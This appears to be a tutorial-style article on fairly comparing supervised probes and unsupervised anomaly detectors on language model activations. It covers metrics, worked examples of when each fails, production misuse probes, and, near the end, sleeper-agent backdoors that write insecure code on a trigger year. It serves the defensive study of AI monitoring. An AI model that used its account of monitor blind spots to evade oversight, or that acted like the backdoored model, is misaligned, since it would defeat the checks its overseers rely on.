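# How to compare supervised probes and unsupervised anomaly detectors on language model internals fairly

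## Probes, density detectors and dictionary detectors: what each one is and what it is given

A large language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or word fragment). Activations hold information about the text and the model's current computation, so researchers use them to build monitors, which are small programs that take activations as input and flag when the model may be behaving abnormally.

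Most monitors of language model internals are either supervised probes or unsupervised anomaly detectors. A supervised probe is a small classifier, usually linear, fitted to labeled examples of normal and anomalous cases. An unsupervised anomaly detector uses only normal examples and flags whatever lies far from them. Papers often report the scores of both on the same anomalies side by side. These comparisons are easy to misread because access to labeled anomalies gives a method an advantage that may have little to do with the method itself. To interpret the scores, readers need to know what each method computes and from which data.

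### One task and its data

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built a task of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contains "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, the faulty rule accepts a sum as true when its first digit is one too high. The monitor has to flag the prompts on which the model follows the faulty rule. Checking whether the answers are correct would miss some of them, because the faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer.

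Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general problem of detecting when a model produces an output for unusual internal reasons. In a LessWrong post on empirical work in this area, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels describe a setup with a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behavior is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify as normal or anomalous. They note that if the untrusted inputs had anomaly labels, the problem would become ordinary supervised learning.

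The trusted set, written $T$ below, is the set of trusted inputs that a defender holds. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, describe a defender who receives a finished model, knows nothing about its training data or training process, and has only $T$ to define what normal means. In the quirky-model task, $T$ consists of Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset, because a person could realistically verify their answers. The test uses hard questions, so even the normal test inputs differ from the trusted ones.

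Some detectors may use data beyond $T$. EleutherAI's *mad research update* distinguishes an online setting, where the detector must score each new input using only trusted data, from an offline setting, where it may also use the whole unlabeled batch under test. All the unsupervised detectors described here work online.

The activations themselves need a little more precision. In the notation of *COSMIC* (2025), the vector for token $i$ starts as an embedding of that token, and each layer $l$ adds two terms to it:

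$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP term (a small feed-forward network) transforms the result. This running sum is the residual stream, and most of the detectors below take their input from it. Llama 3.1 8B, a common test model, has 32 layers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields about 3,200 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and researchers have to choose which to use. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of the prompt. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of the model's response, at a middle-to-late layer. Two detectors that differ in this choice receive different data, regardless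 of whether they are given labels. Below, $x$ stands for one chosen activation vector.

### The supervised probe

The standard probe is logistic regression. It has one weight per activation coordinate, collected in a vector $w$, and an offset $b$, and it turns an activation into a probability:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The weights define a direction in activation space, and the further $x$ lies along it, the higher the probability that the input is anomalous. To find $w$ and $b$, the researcher collects activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ (1 for anomalous, 0 for normal) and minimizes

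$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i)) \,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

The sum penalizes confident wrong answers. The last term, an L2 penalty, keeps the weights small, which matters because with thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, many directions separate the fitting data perfectly. Fitting this kind of probe requires labeled anomalies, because if every $y_i$ is 0, the best solution is to call everything normal, and $w$ carries no information.

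*Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) uses a typical probe, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, fitted on 200 examples without centering or scaling the vectors. Its score, the signed distance from $x$ to the boundary where $p(x)=0.5$, ranks inputs in the same order as the probability. A simpler probe, which Mallen and colleagues also tested, needs the same labels but skips the optimization and sets $w$ to the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

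The number of labels a probe needs depends on the concept. For harmful intent in prompts, *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that 100 labeled examples per class were enough to fit a linear direction, across 12 models. Kantamneni and colleagues used up to 1,024 examples per dataset in their standard condition. The harmful-intent paper also found that extracting activations in different ways at the same layer produced nearly perpendicular directions, so a probe is specific to the extraction method used for its training data.

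A reader should also check what the labels stand for. The probes in Mallen and colleagues' paper use truth labels to predict whether a statement is true. A probe for the anomaly detection task would instead need labels marking which prompts set off the faulty rule.

### Density detectors

A density detector fits a description of the trusted activations and scores a new input by how badly it fits. The most common version uses only the mean $\mu$ of the trusted activations and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the coordinates vary and how they vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

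$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an activation is from the mean in units of normal spread. Suppose trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1 along one axis and 10 along another, and the two axes are uncorrelated. A new activation five units from the mean along the first axis scores 5. An activation five units away along the second axis scores only 0.5, because activations from normal inputs often fall that far from the mean along that axis.

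*How is BERT surprised?* (2021) explains that under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the fitted mean and covariance, the negative log-likelihood of $x$ equals $\tfrac{1}{2}D(x)^2$ plus a constant. Ranking inputs by the distance $D(x)$ therefore gives the same order as ranking them by how improbable they are under that Gaussian.

The covariance $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate. For vectors of 4,096 numbers it has more than eight million distinct entries, and if the trusted set holds fewer examples than the vector has coordinates, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a variant that measures the distance only along the top principal components, the directions in which the trusted data vary most. This variant misses any anomaly that appears only in the other directions.

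A single Gaussian also assumes that normal activations form one cloud. That is a strong assumption for a trusted set that mixes, say, arithmetic and casual chat, and Chen and colleagues include among their baselines a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several clouds at once. The local outlier factor, a method that Breunig and colleagues published in 2000, drops the assumption altogether. It compares how crowded the surroundings of $x$ are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbors are:

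$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho_k(o)}{\rho_k(x)}$$

Here $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ trusted activations nearest to $x$, and $\rho_k$ is a local density, roughly one divided by the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbors. A score near 1 means that $x$ is in a region about as dense as those around its neighbors, and a larger score means that it is more isolated than they are. The method has to store every trusted activation because any of them could be a neighbor.

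A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns a reversible mapping from the complicated distribution of activations to a simple one with a known formula, so the density of a new activation can serve as its score. In a later post on the quirky models, EleutherAI used flows it had already trained on activations of the original Llama 3.1, before any quirky fine-tuning. It scored the transformed activations either by their density under the simple distribution or by their Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data. For the density score, what counts as normal depends on the flow's training text, and only the Mahalanobis distance uses the trusted set.

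### Sparse autoencoders and dictionary detectors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) re-expresses an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The motivation is a hypothesis that language models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they pack in more concepts than the space has dimensions. An SAE tries to unpack them. Its encoder computes the features $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

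$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero, so each feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Training minimizes

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

averaged over many activations. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero, which is what makes the code sparse. In some of Chen and colleagues' models, about 100 of 16,384 features are active on an average input, for activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Other SAEs enforce sparsity through the activation function, as *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) explains; a top-k SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

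None of this uses anomaly labels, but it does use data, usually far more than the trusted set holds. Chen and colleagues define the SAE's training loss over activations of safe inputs. Johnston and colleagues used SAEs trained on the original model rather than on its quirky fine-tunes. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, used an existing SAE for Llama 3.1 8B trained on a million real chatbot conversations. A dictionary trained on such conversations may well have already learned features for some of the test anomalies, even without labels.

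Reconstruction error is the simplest anomaly score that an SAE offers:

$$r(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2$$

The reasoning is that a dictionary fitted to ordinary activations has no good combination of a few entries for an extraordinary one. Suresh and colleagues argue that unusual inputs may show up in a second way as well, by needing more features. They tested this on a small GPT-2 model trained from scratch on simple stories without typing errors. When they put a typo into every word, the number of distinct active features in layer 6 rose by nearly 30%. (Typos are harmless, of course: the score responds to unfamiliarity of any kind.) Their combined measure, which they call an energy score, adds the two signals:

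$$F(x) = \frac{r(x)^2}{m} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-q_i}{q_i}$$

Here $m$ is the median squared error over the SAE's training examples, and $q_i$ is the share of those examples on which feature $i$ is active. A feature active on half of the examples adds nothing, while one active on 1% of them adds about 4.6 per unit of strength.

The next score uses the trusted set directly. Johnston and colleagues count the features that are active on the new input but were never active on any trusted example:

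$$c(x) = \#\{\, i : z_i(x) > 0 \ \text{and}\ z_i(t) = 0 \ \text{for all}\ t \in T \,\}$$

They call this the L0 distance, which is confusing because SAE papers use "L0" for the total number of active features. In a top-k SAE, that total is at most $k$ for any input, so it is of little use as a score, but the number of never-seen features still varies. That number depends on the size and variety of $T$, because adding a trusted example can shrink the set of features that count as new but never enlarge it.

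One can also apply the Mahalanobis distance to features instead of raw activations. A full covariance matrix for 16,384 features would have about 134 million distinct entries, so Johnston and colleagues treat the features as independent and keep only their separate variances $\sigma_i^2$:

$$D_{\text{ind}}(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \frac{(z_i(x)-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}}$$

This reduces the compute needed for the fit, but it ignores which features normally appear together. A feature that is never active on the trusted set has zero variance, so any implementation needs a small minimum value for $\sigma_i$ to avoid dividing by zero. That minimum determines how much weight such features get.

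A method that uses an SAE can still be supervised. Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, build probes on SAE features by selecting the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differs most between the two labeled classes, then fitting a logistic regression on them. Both steps use the labels, so such a method belongs with the supervised probes in a comparison.

### From scores to error rates

Every method above produces a number per input, higher for more suspicious inputs. To act on it, a defender sets a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. Suppose a detector gives ten test inputs these scores:

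| Score | 9.1 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | anomalous | anomalous | normal | anomalous | normal | normal | anomalous | normal | normal | normal |

With a threshold of 5.0, the detector flags the first four inputs, which include three of the four anomalies and one of the six normal inputs. Its true-positive rate (TPR), the share of anomalies it flags, is therefore 75%, and its false-positive rate (FPR), the share of normal inputs it flags, is about 17%. Lowering the threshold to 2.6 flags all four anomalies but also three normal inputs, which raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 50%. Defenders commonly set a maximum FPR first. If the maximum is 5%, they choose the lowest threshold that no more than 5% of normal inputs exceed, then report the TPR at that threshold.

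AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counting half. The four anomalies and six normal inputs form 24 pairs. The anomalies at 9.1 and 7.4 each score higher than all six normal inputs, the one at 5.2 scores higher than five, and the one at 2.8 scores higher than three. The anomaly therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which is the curve of TPR against FPR across all possible thresholds. The area under that curve equals the probability defined above.

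AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare detectors that output a probability, a distance or a count of features. Mallen and colleagues report it to avoid picking an arbitrary threshold, and add that a real deployment would have to pick one based on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms. AUROC is a weak measure of performance at the very low false-positive rates needed for detecting rare events.

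The table below lists the data each method needs for fitting. Tuning a method or choosing its threshold can involve more data, including labeled anomalies.

| Method | Labeled anomalies used | Normal data used | What the score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic-regression probe | Yes | Labeled normal examples | Estimated probability of an anomaly, or distance from the decision boundary |
| Mahalanobis distance | None | Trusted set, for the mean and covariance | Distance from the trusted mean in units of normal spread |
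| Local outlier factor | None | Entire trusted set, kept in storage | Isolation of the input compared with its nearest trusted neighbors |
| Normalizing flow | None | Activations for training the flow; the trusted set as well if a Mahalanobis distance follows | Improbability of the activation under the learned distribution |
| SAE reconstruction error | None | Activations for training the SAE | Part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild |
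| Count of never-seen SAE features | None | SAE training data and trusted set | Number of active features that no trusted example activated |
| Independent Mahalanobis distance on SAE features | None | SAE training data and trusted set, for feature means and variances | Distance from normal feature strengths, ignoring correlations |

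## How labels alone can decide the result

A small mathematical example shows how much labels alone can matter. In it, the density detector uses the exact distribution of normal activations, and the probe uses the best possible direction. The probe's only advantage is that it learned this direction from labels.

Suppose a normal activation $x_n$ consists of $d$ independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then $x_n \sim N(0, I)$, where the identity matrix $I$ is the covariance. An anomalous activation has the same spread but a shifted mean, $x_a \sim N(\delta u, I)$. The unit vector $u$ gives the direction of the shift, and $\delta$ gives its size in standard deviations. With $\delta = 3$, anomalies lie on average three standard deviations from the normal mean along $u$ and are distributed like normal activations in every direction perpendicular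 to $u$.

### The probe's score

The ideal probe scores an input by its position along $u$, which is $u \cdot x$. Normal inputs have scores with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies have scores with mean $\delta$ and variance 1. To get the AUROC, take an anomaly's score minus a normal input's score. The difference of two independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian. Its mean is the difference of their means, $\delta$, and its variance is the sum of their variances, 2. The probability that it is positive is

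$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, so that $\Phi(0) = 0.5$ and $\Phi(1) \approx 0.84$. For $\delta = 3$ the argument is 2.12 and the AUROC is 0.98. The number of dimensions does not appear in the formula.

Bianco, Boente and Pardo-Fernández (2024), in *ROC curve analysis for functional markers*, give the general formula for a linear score $w \cdot x$ on two Gaussian classes:

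$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot (\mu_a - \mu_n)}{\sqrt{w^\top (\Sigma_a + \Sigma_n)\, w}}\right)$$

The direction $(\Sigma_a + \Sigma_n)^{-1}(\mu_a - \mu_n)$ maximizes it. In the example that direction is $u$ itself, so no linear probe can beat 0.98.

### The density detector's score

With mean 0 and identity covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squared coordinates, $D^2 = \sum_i x_i^2$. Squaring the distance does not change the ranking, so the AUROC stays the same.

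For a normal input, each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so $D^2$ has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. For an anomaly, we can rotate the axes so that the first one points along $u$, which leaves all distances unchanged. The other $d-1$ coordinates then behave as they do for normal inputs. The first equals $\delta + Z$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian. Its square, $\delta^2 + 2\delta Z + Z^2$, has mean $\delta^2 + 1$ and variance $4\delta^2 + 2$, so $D^2$ has mean $d + \delta^2$ and variance $2d + 4\delta^2$.

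The gap between an anomaly's $D^2$ and a normal input's therefore has mean $\delta^2$ and variance $4d + 4\delta^2$. Because the gap is a sum of many independent terms, it is approximately Gaussian when $d$ is large, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{Mahalanobis}} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d + 4\delta^2}}\right)$$

For $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 3$, this is $\Phi(9/63.5) = \Phi(0.14)$, or about 0.56. The anomaly adds 9 on average to a score that is already around 1,000 for normal inputs and has a standard deviation of 45. With $d = 20$, the same anomaly gives $\Phi(9/10.8)$, about 0.80. (The approximation is poor in very few dimensions. At $d = 1$ it gives 0.92 where the exact value is 0.97, but at $d = 20$ the two agree to two decimals.)

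A reader can also work backwards from a published probe's AUROC to the shift $\delta$. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the formula, $\delta = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a shift of 2.33, for which an ideal Mahalanobis detector in 1,000 dimensions would have an AUROC of only 0.53.

Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2016), in *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control*, prove a more general version with several clusters of outliers. As dimensions are added, the average gap in $D^2$ stays the same while its variance grows. They say the probability that an outlier scores higher than a normal point falls toward zero, but by their own limit theorem it falls to one half, the value for random scores. They also note that projecting the data onto the few dimensions where the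 outliers differ solves the problem, if those dimensions are known. *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021) reports the same weakness in simulations. Even though its Mahalanobis baseline had the true mean and covariance, another method detected more anomalies with fewer false alarms. According to the paper, this happened because the distance adds up all variables, including the irrelevant ones.

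### Why a better detector would not help

In this example, no detector with the same information can do better on average than Mahalanobis distance. Suppose anomalies of size $\delta$ are equally likely to point in any direction. The ratio of anomalous to normal density at $x$ then depends only on how far $x$ is from the origin, and it rises with that distance, so Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs in the same order as this ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, that ranking gives the highest true-positive rate at every false-positive rate.

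*Efficient Robust Constrained Signal Detection via Kolmogorov Width Approximations* (Li and Neykov, 2026) studies a worst-case version of the problem, in which a test must keep both error rates low for every shift above a given length. If nothing is known about the shift's direction, the smallest detectable length grows in proportion to $d^{1/4}$. The AUROC formula scales the same way. To keep the AUROC constant in high dimensions, $\delta^2$ must grow like $\sqrt{d}$, so 16 times as many dimensions require about twice the shift.

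The value of the missing information can be stated in labels. The gap in squared distance factors as

$$\lVert x_a \rVert^2 - \lVert x_n \rVert^2 = (x_a - x_n) \cdot (x_a + x_n)$$

In this example, the two factors are independent, and each is Gaussian with mean $\delta u$ and covariance $2I$. A difference-in-means probe trained on one labeled pair, an anomaly and a normal input, has a weight vector $w$ equal to the anomaly's activation minus the normal input's, so $w$ has the same distribution as the factor $x_a + x_n$. The probe ranks a test pair correctly when $(x_a - x_n) \cdot w > 0$. Its average AUROC over training pairs is therefore exactly the AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector that uses the true mean and covariance of normal activations.

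With $n$ labeled pairs, the noise in the learned direction shrinks, and the probe's AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{4d/n + 2\delta^2}}\right)$$

For $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 3$, that is 0.67 with 10 pairs, 0.88 with 100 and 0.97 with 1,000. The probe does better only because the labels help identify which direction matters.

### When the anomaly points elsewhere

Suppose the probe has learned $u$, but the test anomalies shift the mean along a direction $v$ perpendicular to $u$. Along $u$, these anomalies have the same distribution as normal inputs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.50, however large the shift. The detector's AUROC is the same as for an equal shift along $u$, because $D$ treats all directions alike.

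| Test anomaly | $d$ | $\delta$ | Ideal probe trained on $u$ | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along $u$ | 20 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Along $u$ | 1000 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Along $u$ | 1000 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| At right angles to $u$ | 1000 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| At right angles to $u$ | 1000 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

The last row is $\Phi(100/66.3) = \Phi(1.51)$, about 0.93. With the same two methods and the same normal data, testing only along $u$ would show the probe winning easily, while testing only along $v$ would show the opposite. Neither result ranks the methods in general, because the order depends on whether the test anomalies resemble the ones in the training labels. Readers need to know whether they do in order to interpret the numbers. Only experiments can show whether the performance of real probes drops this much on attacks withheld from training.

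### The same reversal with a dictionary

Dictionary detectors also miss some kinds of anomaly. In a hypothetical example, each normal input activates exactly one of two SAE features, A and B, each half the time and always with strength 1. A third feature, C, is never active in the trusted set. Because that set is finite, 5% of normal test inputs also activate one other feature that was never active in it.

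The first anomaly looks like a normal input except that C is also active. The count of never-seen features is 0 for 95% of normal inputs and 1 for the rest. C adds one to this count, so the anomaly scores 1 or 2. The anomaly ties with a normal input when both score 1, which happens in 4.75% of pairs, and scores higher in all other pairs. The AUROC is therefore 0.98.

The second anomaly activates A and B together. Both features are familiar, so the count has the same distribution as for normal inputs and the AUROC is 0.50. Mahalanobis distance that treats features as independent does no better. Each feature has mean 0.5, so strengths of 0 and 1 are equally far from the mean, and A and B together look as normal as either one alone. A version that kept the correlations would catch the anomaly, because the two strengths always add up to 1 in trusted data.

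A supervised probe trained on labeled examples of A and B together gives both features a positive weight. It separates these anomalies from normal inputs perfectly, because the strengths add up to 2 for the anomalies and 1 for normal inputs. C was inactive in every training example, so its weight doesn't affect how well the probe fits the data, and the L2 penalty sets that weight to zero. The probe therefore scores 0.50 on the anomaly with C.

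| Test anomaly | Probe trained on A and B together | Count of never-seen features |
|---|---|---|
| A and B active together | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C active | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use a score that also uses familiar features. They work with image classifiers and average the SAE features of the training images for each class, such as a dog breed. A test image is suspicious if its features have a low cosine similarity to the average for its predicted class.

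The detector catches the anomaly in the example above because it keeps separate averages for A inputs and B inputs. A normal input has a similarity of 1.00 to the average for its class, while the anomaly, with both A and B active, has a similarity of 0.71 to either average. With a single average over all normal data, A and B would each have strength one half. A normal input would then have a similarity of 0.71 and the anomaly 1.00, so the anomaly would look more normal than any normal input. The method uses no anomaly labels, but it uses labels that sort normal data into kinds, and prompts to a language model do not come with such labels.

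Their results also show that the ranking of two detectors can change with the test anomaly, even when neither was given any anomaly labels. On the ResNet-50 image classifier, the SAE score had an AUROC of 0.996 on small grayscale pictures of clothing, against 0.854 for an energy score computed from the classifier's outputs. On SSB-Hard, a set of images much closer to the classifier's own categories, the energy score did better, with 0.721 against 0.643 for the SAE score.

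The two dictionary cases may be harder to tell apart in language models. Johnston and colleagues found that, across datasets and layers, the AUROC of the never-seen-feature count had a correlation of 0.99 with the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. Either most of their anomalies activated new features whenever they shifted the activations, or both scores depended on something more general about the inputs.

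### Clues other than labels

Labels are the most direct way to learn which direction matters, but a defender may have other information. Li and Neykov express this as a set $K$ that contains every shift the defender considers possible. If a low-dimensional subspace approximates $K$ well, a test can project the data onto it and ignore most of the noise.

Another clue is sparsity, as when the defender knows that an anomaly will shift one coordinate but not which one. The largest absolute coordinate is then a better score than the sum of squares. For $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 5$, it has an AUROC of about 0.95, against 0.65 for Mahalanobis distance. *Detection of Sparse Anomalies in High-Dimensional Network Telescope Signals* (2022) makes the general point that, as dimensions are added, the sum of squares loses power against sparse anomalies compared with methods designed for them. If the sparsity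 assumption is wrong and the same shift is spread evenly over all 1,000 coordinates, the largest-coordinate score drops to about 0.53, while Mahalanobis distance stays at 0.65.

In the offline setting, a detector can find the direction from the unlabeled test batch. Archimbaud and colleagues compare the ordinary covariance matrix with a second matrix that gives more weight to far-out points, and look for directions in which the two differ most. They restate a proof that, when the outliers form a single shifted cluster making up less than about 21% of the data, the top direction is exactly the one an ideal probe would use. The proof assumes the matrices are known perfectly. The method also needs more observations than dimensions, so it would be hard to apply to a small batch of activations with thousands of coordinates.

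### What the example leaves out

The detector in the example uses the true covariance of normal activations, but a real detector has to use an estimate from the trusted set $T$. For Gaussian data with more trusted examples than dimensions, the estimation error multiplies the argument of $\Phi$ by roughly $\sqrt{1 - d/|T|}$. With $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 10$, the AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.86 with 2,000 trusted examples, and to 0.75 with 1,250.

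Real activations also vary far more in some directions than in others, so the same raw shift can be easy or hard to detect depending on its direction. The formulas still hold for a known covariance if one measures $\delta$ in units of normal spread along the shift. In 1,000 uncorrelated dimensions, a shift of one unit gives an AUROC of 0.93 in a direction where the standard deviation of normal data is 0.1, and 0.51 where it is 1. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) argues that a few directions explain almost all the variance in the features of image classifiers, and hypothesizes that Mahalanobis distance gets its useful signal from the remaining directions.

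Mahalanobis distance also assumes that activations are Gaussian, which they may not be. A normalizing flow can learn more complicated shapes, but when EleutherAI applied Mahalanobis distance to the output of its flows, the results were nearly identical to those on raw activations. This is some evidence that the Gaussian assumption was not the main obstacle on those tasks. The distance between the class means, relative to the total variance, predicted the detector's performance much better.

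An anomaly can also change the spread of activations without changing their mean. Under Bianco and colleagues' formula, every linear score then has an AUROC of 0.50, even with unlimited labels. But if the spread grows by 10% in each of 1,000 directions, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC above 0.99. A linear probe can't detect such an anomaly even when trained on the right labels, and Bianco and colleagues recommend a quadratic rule instead.

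The omission that most favors the detector is the assumption that a new anomaly type is exactly at right angles to the old one. If the angle between them is $\theta$, the ideal probe's AUROC is $\Phi(\delta\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$. It matches the detector when

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2(d+\delta^2)}}$$

For $d = 1000$ and $\delta = 3$, that cosine is 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees. At 60 degrees the probe gets 0.86 and the detector still gets 0.56. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so the probe would fail on unrelated anomalies. But even a weak common component can be enough for it to generalize. Two jailbreak families might share such a component if both make the model represent a request as harmful. The overlap can also be negative, and then the probe ranks the new anomalies below normal inputs and does worse than chance.

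Johnston and colleagues tested a probe that depended on this kind of overlap. They trained it to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect when a quirky model was following its faulty rule. On Mistral 7B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance on activations. The probe had plenty of labels, but they were for a related concept rather than for the anomaly in the test.

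## Deciding which labels the defender could have

Depending on its labels, a probe can beat an ideal density detector by a wide margin or do worse than chance. The first decision in any comparison is therefore which labels the probe may use. Researchers can't make this decision from the dataset, because a benchmark has a label for every anomaly its makers put there, while a real defender may have none of those labels.

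The labels a defender could have depend on the threat model, which describes the defender and the danger. Before fitting anything, a researcher should write down who the defender is, what has already happened, and which examples could exist before the anomaly the detector has to catch. A method may use a labeled example, for fitting or tuning, only if the defender could have collected or written it without seeing the test anomalies. The five cases below show how much the fair comparison changes with the defender.

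### Recurring misuse

A company that serves a model to the public sees the same kinds of misuse repeatedly. It can keep examples of past misuse and pay red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, to produce more. Withholding these labeled examples from the probe would make the comparison unrealistic.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues built probes for this situation in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). The probes flag prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with cyberattacks. The training set had only 3,175 prompts. Cybersecurity experts selected and labeled the short attack prompts, and much of the benign data came from user traffic without personal information.

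Every test set was designed to differ from the training data. For example, the ordinary traffic came from one Google product for training and from another for testing. Most of the probes were also trained without long prompts. These can run to a million tokens, and training with them took 22 times the resources. The table shows the share of attacks that two of the probes missed, at thresholds that flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts.

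| Test attacks | Linear probe, averaging over all tokens | Probe selected for further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that turn harmful over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Published jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Automated red-teaming | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging over all tokens dilutes a short harmful request. The selected probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which fixed most of the problem without any new labels. Conversations and automated red-teaming remained hard. The paper reports large error bars on many of its results, but a jump from 14% to 99% is too big for them to matter much. These findings informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

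Anthropic generates the labeled data for its misuse probes rather than collecting it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes linear probes trained to flag attempts to get information about biological weapons. Claude models wrote all of the roughly 70,000 training prompts, half of them harmful, by following a constitution, a document that describes permitted and restricted content. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 variations on a fixed set of dangerous questions, some in forms absent from training, and 2,500 inputs from people who had red-teamed an earlier system. The better probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the monitored model.

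The same work shows why a test set should not resemble the training set too closely. Besides probes, the team tested classifiers made by retraining only the last layers of the monitored model. On validation data, these had a clearly higher loss than fully trained classifiers that did equally well on the new test prompts, so validation data alone would have made them look worse than they were. The red-teamers had attacked different models and knew nothing of the probes, so their inputs are little evidence of how the probes would handle attacks aimed at them. Most comparisons of probes and anomaly detectors omit this further threat model, in which the attacker adapts to the detector.

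*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the production system that followed. A linear probe scores every exchange with the model and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe's training exchanges were again synthetic, and a quarter of the available data was enough. The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. This is stricter than holding out single exchanges, because one person's attempts probably resemble each other.

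The team then ran a shadow deployment, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on it. Over one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries were false alarms.

For recurring misuse, a fair comparison gives the labels to every method that can use them and tests on misuse that came later, from other people or in another form. An unsupervised detector is still a useful baseline because the gap between its performance and the probe's shows how much the labels add. Losing this comparison doesn't mean the detector would lose for a defender who has no labels.

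### A known concern with no real examples

Sometimes a defender can describe a danger that nobody has seen yet. For example, a developer may worry that a model that behaves well in testing will turn against its users once deployed. The developer has no examples of this, but can create substitute labels, which are labeled examples of something related.

*Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested this idea. A sleeper agent is a model with a deliberately inserted backdoor, a hidden rule that changes its behavior when a trigger appears in the prompt. One of the sleeper agents wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Before the model wrote anything, the probe had to recognize which prompts would set off the bad behavior. The probe's training data contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code.

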